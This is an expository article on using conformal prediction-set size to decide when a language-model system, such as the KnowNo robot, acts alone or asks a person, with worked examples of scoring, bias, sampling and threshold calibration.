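# Prediction-set size as a rule for when a language model should act alone or ask a human

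## What problem does the rule solve, and what does it do?

Prediction-set size is a rule for deciding whether a system built on a language model should act alone or ask a person. The model gives each option on a fixed list a probability, and the options whose probability reaches a certain threshold make up the prediction set. If the set contains exactly one option, the system acts on it; otherwise, it asks a person.

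*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the robot system KnowNo, illustrates the problem with a kitchen example. Someone tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave", but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. If the robot guesses wrong, it could damage the microwave or start a fire, while asking "which bowl?" takes a few seconds. But a robot that asked about every object would save nobody any work. It needs a way to distinguish ambiguous instructions like this one from clear ones like "place the plastic bowl in the microwave", which it can follow without asking.

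### Where the probabilities come from

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to estimate how a given text will continue. It works in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Given the text so far, the model computes a next-token probability for each token in its vocabulary, the estimated chance that the token comes next. To write a sentence, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The user normally sees only the resulting text, not the probabilities.

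The rule needs only the probabilities that the language model assigns to a set of possible actions. In KnowNo, the model first drafts four candidate actions, labeled A to D, and the program adds a fifth option, E, for "an option not listed here". The program then gives the model the instruction and the list, and reads how probable each letter is as the next token of the answer. This produces five probabilities that sum to one. One might be for "put the plastic bowl in the microwave" and another for "put the metal bowl in the microwave".

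A model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer. Training does not ensure that a model's probabilities match the true ones, though Ren and colleagues allow that it may bring them close, since it rewards the model for predicting text well. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (Campos, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the statistical method behind the rule, lists poor calibration among the common faults of language systems, meaning that the confidence a system reports does not match how often it is right. For example, a model might give each of a hundred answers a probability of 0.9 and get only seventy of them right. Researchers call output that is plausible and confident but false "hallucination".

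The bowl adds a difficulty that a better model might not remove, because the speaker didn't say which bowl they meant. The plastic bowl is the more sensible guess, since metal may be unsafe in a microwave. But the food may be in the metal bowl, in which case the person would probably want to move it to another dish first. If there were two plastic bowls on the counter, common sense would not help the model choose between them.

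If the robot reports only its best guess, all of this is lost. Suppose the model gives the plastic bowl 0.48 and the metal bowl 0.41. Its best guess is "plastic bowl", just as it would be if it gave them 0.93 and 0.03. Campos and colleagues identify this as the weakness of single predictions, which carry no information about their own uncertainty. A prediction set keeps part of that information because it also includes the second-best option when that option is close enough to the best one.

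### One option, several options, or none

The threshold, tau, is the lowest probability at which an option enters the set. Conformal prediction, the method that Campos and colleagues survey, computes tau from past cases with known answers, so that the sets contain the right answer at a rate the user has chosen. The table applies an assumed tau of 0.30 to three instructions, with invented probabilities and the same list of options each time.

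| Instruction | A: plastic bowl in microwave | B: metal bowl in microwave | C: plastic bowl in sink | D: metal bowl in sink | E: not listed | Prediction set | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Place the plastic bowl in the microwave" | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | A | Act |
| "Place the bowl in the microwave" | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | A, B | Ask |
| "Sort the bowl out" | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.22 | Empty | Ask |

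The first instruction yields a set with one option, called a singleton, so the robot puts the plastic bowl in the microwave without asking anyone. This happens only when the most probable option reaches the threshold and the runner-up falls short of it. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) applies the rule to a group of language models that debate a question and pool their probabilities. It stresses the second condition, because when the models split, the runner-up stays in the set and the case goes to a human. *No Need for Learning to Defer* (2025) uses the rule outside language models, to label images. The system accepts the model's label when it is the only one in the set, and otherwise chooses a human expert suited to the case from a pool.

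With the second instruction, two of the five options remain, and the robot asks the person about both. The person learns that the robot is unsure and which options are still open. The question can be as short as "the plastic bowl or the metal one?" In KnowNo, the person picks the right option if the set contains it and halts the robot if it does not.

The third instruction produces an empty set because the model spread its probability over several options and none reached 0.30. Option A may still be what the speaker wanted, but the system has no shortlist to give the person when it asks for help. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) treats an empty set as an explicit abstention and an oversized set as an implicit one, and lets the practitioner decide how many options are too many. The rule described here sets the strictest possible limit, since the system does not act even when the set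 has only two options.

Since the five probabilities must sum to one, the threshold also limits the size of the set. At 0.30, no more than three options can qualify. Above 0.50, no more than one can, so the model asks a human only when the set is empty. A threshold of 0.20 or lower rules out empty sets on a list of five, because the most likely option always has a probability of at least 0.20.

### Errors against requests

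The rule addresses a trade-off between the number of errors a system makes when it decides alone and the help rate, which is the share of decisions on which it asks a person. A robot could avoid all unaided errors by always asking, or reduce the help rate to zero by never asking. Ren and colleagues therefore set two aims: the robot should reach a level of task success that the user specifies, and it should ask for as little help as possible in doing so.

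Whether a model asks for little help depends on how help is measured. Ren and colleagues' formal objective is to minimize the average number of options the person sees. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) focuses on the step from one option to two, because a second option may bring a human into the process or force a change in the workflow. A shortlist of four takes longer to read than a shortlist of two, but each interrupts the person once. A method could therefore shorten many long lists without changing the help rate.

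Raising the threshold reduces requests for help when it removes runners-up from the set, but adds requests once it removes favourites too. In the earlier example of an ambiguous instruction, the plastic bowl has a probability of 0.48 and the metal one 0.41. At a threshold of 0.03, four options enter the set and the robot asks. At 0.30, two enter and it still asks. At 0.45, only the plastic bowl is left, so the robot acts, even though that option's probability is below one half. At 0.50, the set is empty and the robot asks again.

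The idea of a classifier that can decline to answer is much older than language models. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, studied machines that read printed characters on business documents such as cheques. Such a machine could name a character or reject it as ambiguous, for instance when the second-strongest signal was too close to the strongest. In 1970, Chow gave the best rule for a known distribution of characters, which is to reject whenever the highest probability falls below a threshold. Rejection can prevent errors by sending characters for a rescan or manual inspection, but it also discards some answers that would have been correct. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, used the name selective classification for this approach and described its central trade-off as between the error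 rate on accepted cases and the share of cases accepted.

### Coverage is not accuracy

Chow's machine gave one answer or none. A prediction set can contain several answers, which changes what counts as a mistake. In work on document recognition, Ha (1997) described an early relative of the prediction set, a "class-selective" rule that drops only the least likely classes. The rule makes an error only if it drops the true class. Keeping more classes reduces such errors, so Ha judged rules by both the error rate and the average number of classes kept.

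The central quantity in conformal prediction is coverage, the share of cases in which the prediction set contains the right answer. A set of two bowls that includes the right one counts as covered, although the system has not yet chosen between them. An empty set always counts as a miss, even though the robot cautiously asked for help. Accuracy among the answers acted on is a different figure, the share of one-option sets whose single member was right.

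Coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the right option, can differ from the robot's accuracy when it acts alone, as an invented example shows. Out of 100 instructions, 60 give one-option sets and 40 give sets with several options, and the user has accepted a target error level (alpha) of 10%. If all 40 larger sets contain the right option and the robot is right on 50 of the 60 instructions it handles alone, coverage is 90%, as the user wanted, but accuracy on the unaided decisions is about 83%. If instead the robot is right on 57 of the 60 and 33 of the larger sets contain the right option, coverage is still 90%, but unaided accuracy is 95%. The help rate is 40% in both cases.

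Coverage is a reasonable thing to promise for the robot and the person together. If the human always helps accurately, as Ren and colleagues assume, a task fails only when the set leaves out the right option, so 90 of the 100 tasks succeed in both versions of the example. The versions differ in how the other ten fail. In the first, the robot takes a wrong action in all ten, and nobody checks it. In the second, it takes a wrong action in only three. The other seven reach a person, who sees that the right option is missing and stops the robot.

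*From Debate to Decision* notes that a one-option set does not guarantee a correct answer, because the coverage guarantee holds on average over all cases, not separately for sets of each size. Campos and colleagues point out that it does not hold for each individual input either. A user who sets alpha at 10% therefore cannot conclude that the bowl now on its way into the microwave has a 90% probability of being the right one.

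The word "coverage" can cause this confusion because it has a different meaning in work on selective classification, where El-Yaniv and Wiener use it for the share of cases that the classifier answers at all. In the example, the robot acts alone on 60% of instructions, so coverage in their sense would be 60%, while conformal coverage is 90%.

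## How is an open decision turned into a choice from a fixed list?

A person who tells a robot to put a bowl in the microwave does not supply a list of options. Countless sentences could describe the robot's next step, and a language model can assign a probability to each. Comparing those probabilities directly works badly, so KnowNo has the model choose a letter from a list of options instead.

### Why sentence probabilities mislead

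To find the probability of a sentence, a program multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it. For a sentence y with tokens t1 to tk, this is

p(y) = p(t1) × p(t2 | t1) × … × p(tk | t1, …, tk−1)

No token's probability exceeds one, so an extra token almost always lowers the product. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a sentence of five tokens scores 0.33 and a sentence of ten tokens scores 0.11. Because of this length bias, a short description of a bad action can score higher than a long description of a good one.

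Paraphrases also cause trouble, because each wording of the same action has its own probability. Ren and colleagues give the example of "open the top drawer and put the sponge in it", which a model could also phrase as "put the sponge in the top drawer by first opening it". Suppose a model gives the top drawer a total probability of 0.60, spread evenly over four wordings, and gives the middle drawer 0.25 in a single wording. Each top-drawer sentence then has a probability of only 0.15, so the middle-drawer sentence has the highest probability.

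A program can correct for length by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities, which is the idea behind perplexity, but this doesn't correct for paraphrases. Kuhn and colleagues, whose work partly inspired KnowNo, sampled answers and grouped them by meaning, but this takes many samples.

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo's letters with both kinds of sentence score in a simulation where a robot arm moves blocks and bowls around a tabletop. The target error level was 15%. The table shows how often the robot asked for help and, in brackets, the average number of options in the prediction set.

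| What the instruction left unclear | Variance in option length | Letters | Sentence probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which object ("the receptacle") | 1.52 | 18% (1.18) | 32% (1.33) | 36% (1.35) |
| Where to put it ("next to the bowl") | 2.81 | 69% (2.23) | 82% (2.50) | 88% (2.67) |
| How many ("a few blocks") | 8.51 | 79% (2.17) | 100% (4.06) | 100% (4.06) |

Sentence scores did worst in the setting where the options varied most in length. The average set there held four of the five options, and the robot asked for help every time. But perplexity, which corrects for length, did no better than the raw product. Ren and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice format may also make the model's confidence more accurate. Tests in three settings with one model are too limited to show how much of the gain comes from this effect.

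### From sentences to letters

KnowNo first prompts the language model with a description of the scene, the instruction and a few worked examples, each listing four possible next steps that differ in meaning. The model then drafts four next steps for the new instruction. When a person said "Put the Coke in the drawer please" in a kitchen with two drawers, the drafts were to pick up the Coke, put it in the top drawer, put it in the bottom drawer, and pick up the Pepsi.

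The program shuffles the drafts together with "an option not listed here" before labelling them, so the added option can get any letter (it was D in the Coke example). The second prompt contains the same scene and instruction, the labelled list and a request for a single letter.

Suppose that, for the two bowls, the model gives A 0.384, B 0.328, C 0.040, D 0.016 and E 0.032. These add up to 0.80. The remaining 0.20 belongs to other tokens, such as "The" or "Put", which might begin a full sentence. The program ignores them and divides each letter's probability by 0.80:

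f(y) = p(y) / [p(A) + p(B) + p(C) + p(D) + p(E)]

Dividing each letter's probability by their total, a step called renormalization, gives scores of 0.48, 0.41, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.04, which sum to one. These scores don't show how large the total was. If the letters had shared a probability of only 0.05, the scores could have been the same, even though the model would almost certainly have written something else, perhaps a refusal. A careful developer would check the total before dividing.

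Every candidate is now one token long, so length no longer matters. Paraphrases no longer matter either, as long as the four drafts differ in meaning. If the model drafted the plastic bowl twice in different words, its 0.48 might split into 0.24 and 0.24. Both would fall below a threshold of 0.30, leaving only the metal bowl, at 0.41, and the robot would put it in the microwave without asking.

### Lists that come with the task

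For many decisions, the options are known in advance, such as the tools a software agent may call, the actions a machine can perform, or the diagnoses a clinic handles. A developer can write the list once and check it for gaps and duplicates, so a model doesn't need to draft it. A model-drafted list can cover situations nobody foresaw, but it requires an extra call, and its quality depends on the model.

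In 2026, companies began to sell "decision models", which take a question and a fixed list of choices and return a probability for each choice instead of text. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, tested the decision models Jev from TypeSafe AI, d1 from Liquid AI and GPT-6 Luna Decisions from OpenAI. The choices in these tests were software tools, passages that might help answer a question, or articles of the European Convention on Human Rights that may have been violated in a case.

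With an ordinary language model, a developer can restrict decoding, the step in which the program picks the next token. Before each pick, the program sets the probability of every invalid token to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. For single letters, this gives the same scores as the division above. Tool names often span several tokens, so the program must work out at each step which tokens could still lead to a valid name.

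Restricting the output one token at a time can distort the scores. Suppose the only valid names are "open_file" and "run_test", and the model gives "open" a probability of 0.6 and "run" 0.4. After "open", it gives "_file" 0.01, because nearly all the probability goes to "_browser", which is not on the list. After "run", it gives "_test" 0.9. The probabilities of the full names are therefore 0.006 for "open_file" and 0.36 for "run_test". But restricted decoding raises the 0.01 to 1, since "_file" is the only valid continuation, and so produces "open_file" 60% of the time. Labelling the tools with letters avoids this.

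### When the right choice is missing

Restricted decoding always produces an option from the list, even if none is right. Renormalized scores have the same weakness, because they sum to one whatever is on the list. Munot measured the effect by giving models lists with no correct option. The highest probability still averaged 0.74 to 0.87 on the tool and human-rights lists, depending on the model, and 0.49 to 0.71 on the passages. If one option has a probability of 0.80, no other can exceed 0.20, so at a threshold of 0.30 it would form a one-option set and the system would act on a wrong answer.

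The "not listed" option is meant to prevent this. When Munot added "none of the above", the models chose it for 93% to 100% of lists filled with random, unrelated choices, and for 79% to 88% of lists when the wrong passages came from the original question and so looked relevant. They chose it for only 7% to 37% of the human-rights cases in which no article had been violated.

*When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) found a similar weakness in six models that answer questions about videos. Removing the right answer barely lowered their confidence in the option they chose, and "none of the above" usually received a probability close to zero. This is worrying for a system like KnowNo, whose wrong options are rarely random because the model drafts them to be plausible.

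If the prediction set includes "an option not listed here" along with other options, and it is correct, the person tells the robot what to do instead. If it is the only option in the set, the system must make an exception to the usual rule for one-option sets and ask the person, because there is no action to carry out.

### Label and position bias

A language model can give a letter more probability regardless of which option it labels. In 2023, Ren and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was biased towards D and E over A and B. KnowNo asked for help in 86% of cases with GPT-3.5 and 67% with Google's PaLM-2L, at the same target error level. The bias probably accounts for some of that gap, though the two models also differed in other ways.

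Newer models show less of this bias, at least in English. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the right answer to every four-option question in the MMLU benchmark at A, then at B, C and D, and measured the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy across the four positions. When the models answered directly, without worked examples, the gap was 15.3 percentage points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Adding five worked examples to the prompt widened Qwen3-1.7B's gap to 56.9 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap for most of the models, but GPT-5.2's stayed at 3.6 points and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 1.6 to 3.4. No model's gap was then much above 5 points in English, but GPT-5.2's was 20.8 points in Chinese.

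A bias can change a prediction set without changing accuracy, because the model's top choice may stay the same while the runner-up falls below the threshold. Munot tested the probabilities with lists of five copies of a correct choice that differed only in position and a random name, so each copy should have received 0.20. The average gap between the highest and lowest probabilities was 17 to 26 percentage points for Jev and 37 to 79 points for the other two models, which picked the first copy in 76% to 98% of their answers. On one such list, GPT-6 Luna Decisions gave the first copy 0.82 and none of the others more than 0.09. Yet moving the only correct tool in a list of ten from first place to last changed the accuracy of Jev and d1 by no more than 4 points.

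At a threshold of 0.30, the list with a copy at 0.82 would give a one-option set. This does no harm when the copies are identical, but concentrating probability on one option could also hide a real ambiguity. One of Munot's questions asks which of two tennis players is older, and answering it requires two passages, each giving one player's date of birth. The instruction was to choose every passage that supports the answer, but all three models gave one passage more than 0.90 and the other less than 0.10. Both choices are correct in these tests, whereas the person with two bowls has one in mind. Still, a model that concentrates its probability this way might not show that the second bowl was a serious candidate.

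Shuffling the options, as KnowNo does, prevents the order of the drafts from influencing every decision in the same direction. This matters because models also tend to follow patterns when they write lists. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that most of the models it tested tended to put the right answer at A when they wrote mathematics questions, and that larger models were not reliably better. Position bias can still affect each decision after a single shuffle, but which option benefits is left to chance.

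A more thorough remedy is to ask about the same list in several orders and average each option's probability. If the plastic bowl scores 0.60 in first place and 0.36 in last place, the average is 0.48. Five options have 120 possible orders, but five calls are enough to put each option in each position once. *SCOPE* (2025) describes a method that takes less compute, called PriDe and developed by Zheng and colleagues. It uses 5% of the data to estimate how much probability the model gives each label regardless of the option attached to it, then corrects the remaining answers for this bias.

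### When the interface gives no probabilities

Anyone who runs a model with published weights on their own computers can read the probability of every token. Users of a closed model can see only what the provider's interface returns. Some interfaces return only text. Others also give the logarithms of the probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens, and a label outside those few has no score. A logarithm of −0.73 corresponds to a probability of about 0.48.

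Decision models return a probability for every choice, but some probabilities can be rounded or missing. In October 2026, Jev and GPT-6 Luna Decisions rounded to two decimals, so a probability of 0.004 would appear as zero. Munot also reports that GPT-6 Luna Decisions refused 11.7% of the lists and yes-or-no questions it received and gave no probabilities for them. A system that follows the rule would have to pass those cases to a person.

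If the model's probabilities aren't available, a program can send it the same question many times and count the answers. If the plastic bowl is the answer in 10 of 20 replies and the metal bowl in 8, their scores are 0.50 and 0.40. The program must sample the model's tokens with some randomness, or all 20 replies may be the same.

Precise estimates require many samples. Su, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *API Is Enough*, calculate that a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence requires (1.96 / 0.02)² = 9,604 samples per question. They use about 30, reasoning that conformal prediction depends on how the scores rank, not on their exact values. Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, draw 20 samples for questions with four options and 50 for most questions with ten.

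With only 20 replies, every score is a multiple of 0.05, and chance can change the prediction set. If the metal bowl's true probability is 0.41, it will appear in fewer than six of the 20 replies about 11% of the time. Its score then falls below a threshold of 0.30, and the robot will usually act on the plastic bowl alone. Many options also get the same score, so no threshold can separate them. Su and colleagues break these ties by also measuring how widely the replies to a question vary and how close in meaning an option is to the most frequent reply.

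An option that never appears scores zero. Ren and colleagues asked the model 20 times with different worked examples in the prompt, and in some scenarios it never chose the right option, so asking for more help eventually stopped improving the results. The sampling settings can make this worse. Wang and colleagues use a common setting that keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them until their combined probability reaches 0.9. In the bowl example, this setting would keep A, B and C, whose probabilities add up to 0.94, and would never draw D or E. If E is the "not listed" option, the system would then have no way to detect that the list is incomplete.

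Wang and colleagues derive the lowest target error level that such samples can support. If the right answer never appeared in the samples for m of the N calibration questions, the limit is m / (N + 1). With 40 such questions out of 500, the limit is about 8%, so a user could not meaningfully ask for 5%.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, by Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, gets around this limit for free-text answers by adding an option called "Everything Else", which stands for every answer the model has not produced. A set that includes this option always contains the right answer but gives the user almost no information. The method therefore estimates the chance that the right answer is still unseen, and adds the option as rarely as it can. A standard estimate is the share of samples whose answer appeared only once. If three of ten samples gave an answer that no other sample gave,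 the chance is about 30%. The method also keeps sampling while another reply would substantially reduce that chance.

Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, roughly halves the sampling needed by stopping once the ranking of the answers is clear enough. But more samples only give a better estimate of which answers the model tends to produce. Mouzouni points out that if the most frequent answer is wrong, further samples make it look more certain.

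The substitute that needs the least computation is asking the model to state its certainty, for example "A: 70%, B: 20%". This takes one extra call, or none if the model includes the figures in its answer. But the model generates these figures as text, and they may not match the probabilities it uses to generate words. It may also give many options the same round figure. Ren and colleagues tried two simpler versions. One asked the model which options might be correct, and it did worst of all the methods they compared. The other asked the model to label its own plan "Certain" or "Uncertain". It did well at some levels of success, but it gives the user no threshold to adjust.

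### Reasoning before the answer

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, for instance, lists five levels of reasoning effort, from low to max, and none of them turns reasoning off. The probability of the label then depends on both the reasoning and the question. If the model has just written "the plastic bowl is safe in a microwave, so the answer is A", the next letter is almost certain to be A. That probability mostly reflects how well A fits the preceding text, and may no longer reflect the model's earlier uncertainty about the two bowls.

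*Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) compared direct answers with answers given after reasoning. Reasoning made the models more confident in their chosen option, and the increase was larger when the option was wrong. For most models, confidence also predicted accuracy less well after reasoning. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that work with both images and text on 200 visual mathematics problems. The models reasoned and answered repeatedly, with their earlier attempts still in view. After one round, the probability of the answer was already close to one, although the models had not become more accurate.

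Scores near one are hard to use because a threshold would have to separate values such as 0.9998 and 0.9991, which both round to 1.00 at two decimals. Where the interface allows it, reading the letters' scores without having the model reason first avoids this problem, but loses any accuracy the reasoning adds. It also brings back position bias, which Li and colleagues found had almost disappeared in a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 that reasons at length.

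A program could instead score the tokens of the reasoning itself, but length affects this score too. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) found that when programs use token probabilities to pick out good chains of reasoning, much of what they detect is the chains' length. Shorter chains are more often correct, so a method that mainly measures length can appear to measure confidence.

Sampling several chains and counting their final answers avoids token probabilities but requires generating a full chain for each sample. It also relies on wrong answers seldom agreeing. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, and argues that reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. If eight chains out of ten choose the same wrong bowl, that bowl scores 0.8, just as the right one would if eight chains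 chose it.

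## How is the threshold set, and what does it guarantee?

To decide whether to act, the robot needs a cut-off as well as scores such as 0.48 for the plastic bowl. A developer who guessed the cut-off would not know how often the right option scores below it. Split conformal prediction, the most widely used form of conformal prediction, is a method for calculating the cut-off.

### Computing tau

The developer first collects N cases of the kind the system will face. For each case, the model produces its option list and probabilities as it would in use, and a person marks the right option. These cases form the calibration set. The "split" in split conformal prediction means that this set is separate from the data used to build the model. Full conformal prediction, an older version, has no separate set, but Campos and colleagues explain that it requires refitting the model for every possible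 answer to every new case. This is infeasible with a large language model.

Once the user has chosen a target error level, alpha, the calculation has four steps:

1. Give the right option in each calibration case a nonconformity score of 1 minus its probability.
2. Sort the N scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − alpha)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
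3. Set tau to 1 minus that score.
4. For each new case, keep every option whose probability is at least tau.

Papers usually call the score from step 2 "q-hat" and write tau as 1 − q-hat. The calculation doesn't use the probabilities of the wrong options in the calibration cases.

Suppose a developer has nine calibration cases and sets alpha at 0.2.

| Rank of score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
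|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of right option | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Score | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

The rank is (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. The eighth-smallest score is 0.60, so tau is 0.40.

Suppose the robot receives three new instructions, each with four options. For the first, the probabilities are 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, so only the top option reaches the 0.40 threshold and the robot acts. For the second, they are 0.55, 0.41, 0.03 and 0.01, so two options reach the threshold and the robot asks about both. For the third, they are 0.35, 0.33, 0.20 and 0.12, so no option reaches the threshold, the set is empty, and the robot asks without a shortlist.

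The option at 0.41 was barely included in the prediction set. If the calibration case at 0.40 had been at 0.42, tau would have been 0.42 and the robot would have acted on the option at 0.55. With only nine calibration cases, a change in one can determine whether the robot asks or acts.

Campos and colleagues describe another way to get the same sets, which shows how each option depends on alpha. To compute an option's p-value, they count the calibration cases whose right option had a probability no higher than this option's, add one, and divide by N + 1. The option stays in the set if its p-value exceeds alpha. The option at 0.70 has a p-value of 5/10 and its runner-up at 0.20 has 2/10, so the robot acts on that instruction at any alpha from 0.2 up to just below 0.5. The options at 0.55 and 0.41 both have a p-value of 3/10, because no calibration case lies between them. Both leave the set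 when alpha reaches 0.3, so the robot doesn't act on that instruction at any alpha.

The calibration set must also be large enough for the target error rate, alpha. With nine cases and an alpha of 0.05, the formula gives rank 10, which does not exist, so the only safe course is to keep every option. The smallest workable set has 1/alpha − 1 cases, which is 19 for an alpha of 0.05 and 99 for an alpha of 0.01.

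### Why the model's probabilities can be wrong

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint distribution. Cases drawn independently from the same source are always exchangeable. This assumption is slightly weaker than independence, since cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable even though each card changes the odds for the next.

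The right option has a score in each of the nine calibration cases and in the new case, which makes ten scores. Exchangeability means that the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, from smallest to largest. The right option in the new case enters the prediction set if its score is no higher than the eighth-smallest calibration score. Leaving ties aside, that happens exactly when the new score is among the eight smallest of the ten, which has a probability of 8/10.

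With N calibration cases the probability is k/(N + 1), and step 2 chose k to make this at least 1 − alpha. Campos and colleagues give the full result, which they credit to Vovk and colleagues:

1 − alpha ≤ P(right option is in the set) ≤ 1 − alpha + 1/(N + 1)

The upper limit holds only if ties are broken at random, because ties can only add options to the set. With 400 cases, this limit is a quarter of a percentage point above the target.

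The argument also explains the "+ 1" in the rank, which counts the new case. Suppose a developer with ten calibration cases and an alpha of 0.2 took the eighth-smallest score because eight is 80% of ten. Coverage would be 8/11, or 73%. The formula gives the ninth-smallest score, which raises coverage to 9/11, or 82%.

The argument uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't assume that a probability of 0.70 means being right 70% of the time. Squaring all the model's probabilities would lower tau from 0.40 to 0.16 and leave every prediction set the same. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, stress that coverage holds even when the model fits the data extremely badly and the calibration set is small.

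A bad model makes the sets larger. A model that always gave each of five options 0.20 would have a tau of 0.20, so every set would contain all five options and the robot would always ask. Sets can also meet the guarantee and still be useless. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the case where the scores are pure noise, so each set is a random selection of options, large enough to contain the right one at the chosen rate.

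*From Debate to Decision*, which tests models that debate each other, shows how far tau can move to compensate for misplaced confidence. Each question had ten options, and the target was 95% coverage. After the last round of debate, tau was 0.26 for mathematics questions, and the average set held 1.01 options. For law questions, the models had given the right answer so little probability in some calibration cases that tau fell to 0.003, and the average set held 6.91 options. Coverage was close to the target in both subjects, at 94.5% for mathematics and 96.4% for law.

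If the developer changes the prompt, the model or the way the options are drafted after calibration, the scores change and the guarantee for the old tau no longer applies. Nor does it apply if a robot moves to a household whose requests differ from those in the calibration set.

### The average calibration set and the one actually drawn

The probability in this guarantee is over random draws of both the calibration set and the new case. If a thousand developers each collected nine cases, computed tau, and tried it on one new instruction, about 800 would find the right option in their prediction set. But a developer in practice computes tau once and then uses it on thousands of instructions. If the nine cases happened to be easy, tau will be too high for all those instructions.

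The coverage that a fixed tau achieves over an endless run of new cases therefore varies from one calibration set to the next. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, worked out how much it can vary. In the form that Angelopoulos and Bates use, if there are no ties,

coverage given the calibration set ~ Beta(N + 1 − l, l), where l = ⌊(N + 1) × alpha⌋

The Beta distribution describes quantities between zero and one. The brackets mean rounding down. For nine cases and an alpha of 0.2, the distribution is Beta(8, 2). Its mean is 80%, as the guarantee requires, but about one developer in five would get coverage below 70%, and about one in fourteen would get coverage below 60%.

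Coverage varies less between calibration sets when the sets are larger. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 cases for most purposes, since coverage then typically lies between 88% and 92% for a 90% target. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases in KnowNo. Labeling them took about an hour and a half for single decisions and about four hours for tasks with several steps. With 400 cases and an 85% target, nearly half of possible calibration sets would give coverage below the target, and one in a hundred would give coverage below about 81%.

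Ren and colleagues wanted 99% confidence that the calibration set they had actually drawn would deliver the promised coverage, so they calibrated at a stricter level than the one they promised. This limits the risk that a bad threshold passes calibration by chance. For example, suppose a threshold leaves out the right option in exactly 15% of all cases. Among 400 calibration cases, it would leave out the right option in about 60 on average. Under the binomial distribution, the probability that it would do so in 43 or fewer is about 0.8%, and in 44 or fewer about 1.3%. A developer who will accept a 1% risk of being misled can therefore choose a tau that leaves out the right option in at most 43 of the calibration cases.

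The threshold is then the 357th-smallest score, whereas an alpha of 15% would have given the 341st. The alpha used for calibration is 44/401, or about 11.0%, the highest at which the first percentile of the Beta distribution of coverage is still at least 85%. The extra confidence raises average coverage to 357/401, or 89%, about four points more than the user asked for, and makes the prediction sets larger.

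Vovk also gives a formula that needs no binomial table. The developer subtracts √(−ln δ / 2N) from the target error rate, where δ is the accepted risk of a misleading calibration set. With N = 400 and δ = 0.01, this lowers a 15% target by 7.6 percentage points to 7.4%. Vovk calls the formula simple but somewhat crude, and here it would lower tau much further than necessary. The exact calculation needs at least 29 calibration cases to guarantee 85% coverage with 99% confidence. With 29 cases, tau is the lowest probability that any right option received in the calibration set.

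### Adding up probabilities instead

The plain score, 1 minus the probability, is calculated separately for each option. A common alternative, Adaptive Prediction Sets (APS), adds options from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a cut-off. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) traces APS to a 2020 paper by Romano and colleagues. If a model's probabilities were perfect, one could get 80% coverage without calibration by adding options until they totalled at least 0.80. Ren and colleagues compared a method of this kind, which they called Simple Set, with KnowNo. Simple Set does not guarantee coverage, because real probabilities are not perfect.

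In APS, an option's score is its own probability plus that of every option ranked above it. If a calibration case has probabilities of 0.55, 0.41, 0.03 and 0.01 and the second option is right, the score for that case is 0.96. The developer scores the right option in every calibration case and sets the cut-off to the score at the same rank k as before. The table uses an invented cut-off of 0.85 and the version of APS in Angelopoulos and Bates, which also keeps the option that brings the total to or above the cut-off, so no set is empty.

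| Probabilities | Plain score, tau = 0.40 | APS, cut-off = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.08, 0.02 | One option: act | Two options: ask |
| 0.55, 0.41, 0.03, 0.01 | Two options: ask | Two options: ask |
| 0.35, 0.33, 0.20, 0.12 | Empty: ask without a shortlist | Three options: ask |

With this version of APS, the robot acts without asking only if its most probable option reaches 0.85 by itself. The person gets a shortlist in the most uncertain case, but the robot also asks about an instruction that it would have acted on without asking under the plain score.

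Another version, in *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), multiplies the option's own probability by a random number between zero and one, which brings coverage exactly to the target. But whether the robot acts or asks can then depend on the random number. In the top row of the table, the runner-up's score would be 0.70 plus a random share of 0.20, which is at most 0.85 in three draws out of four. The robot would therefore ask three times out of four and act once, given the same instruction and the same probabilities.

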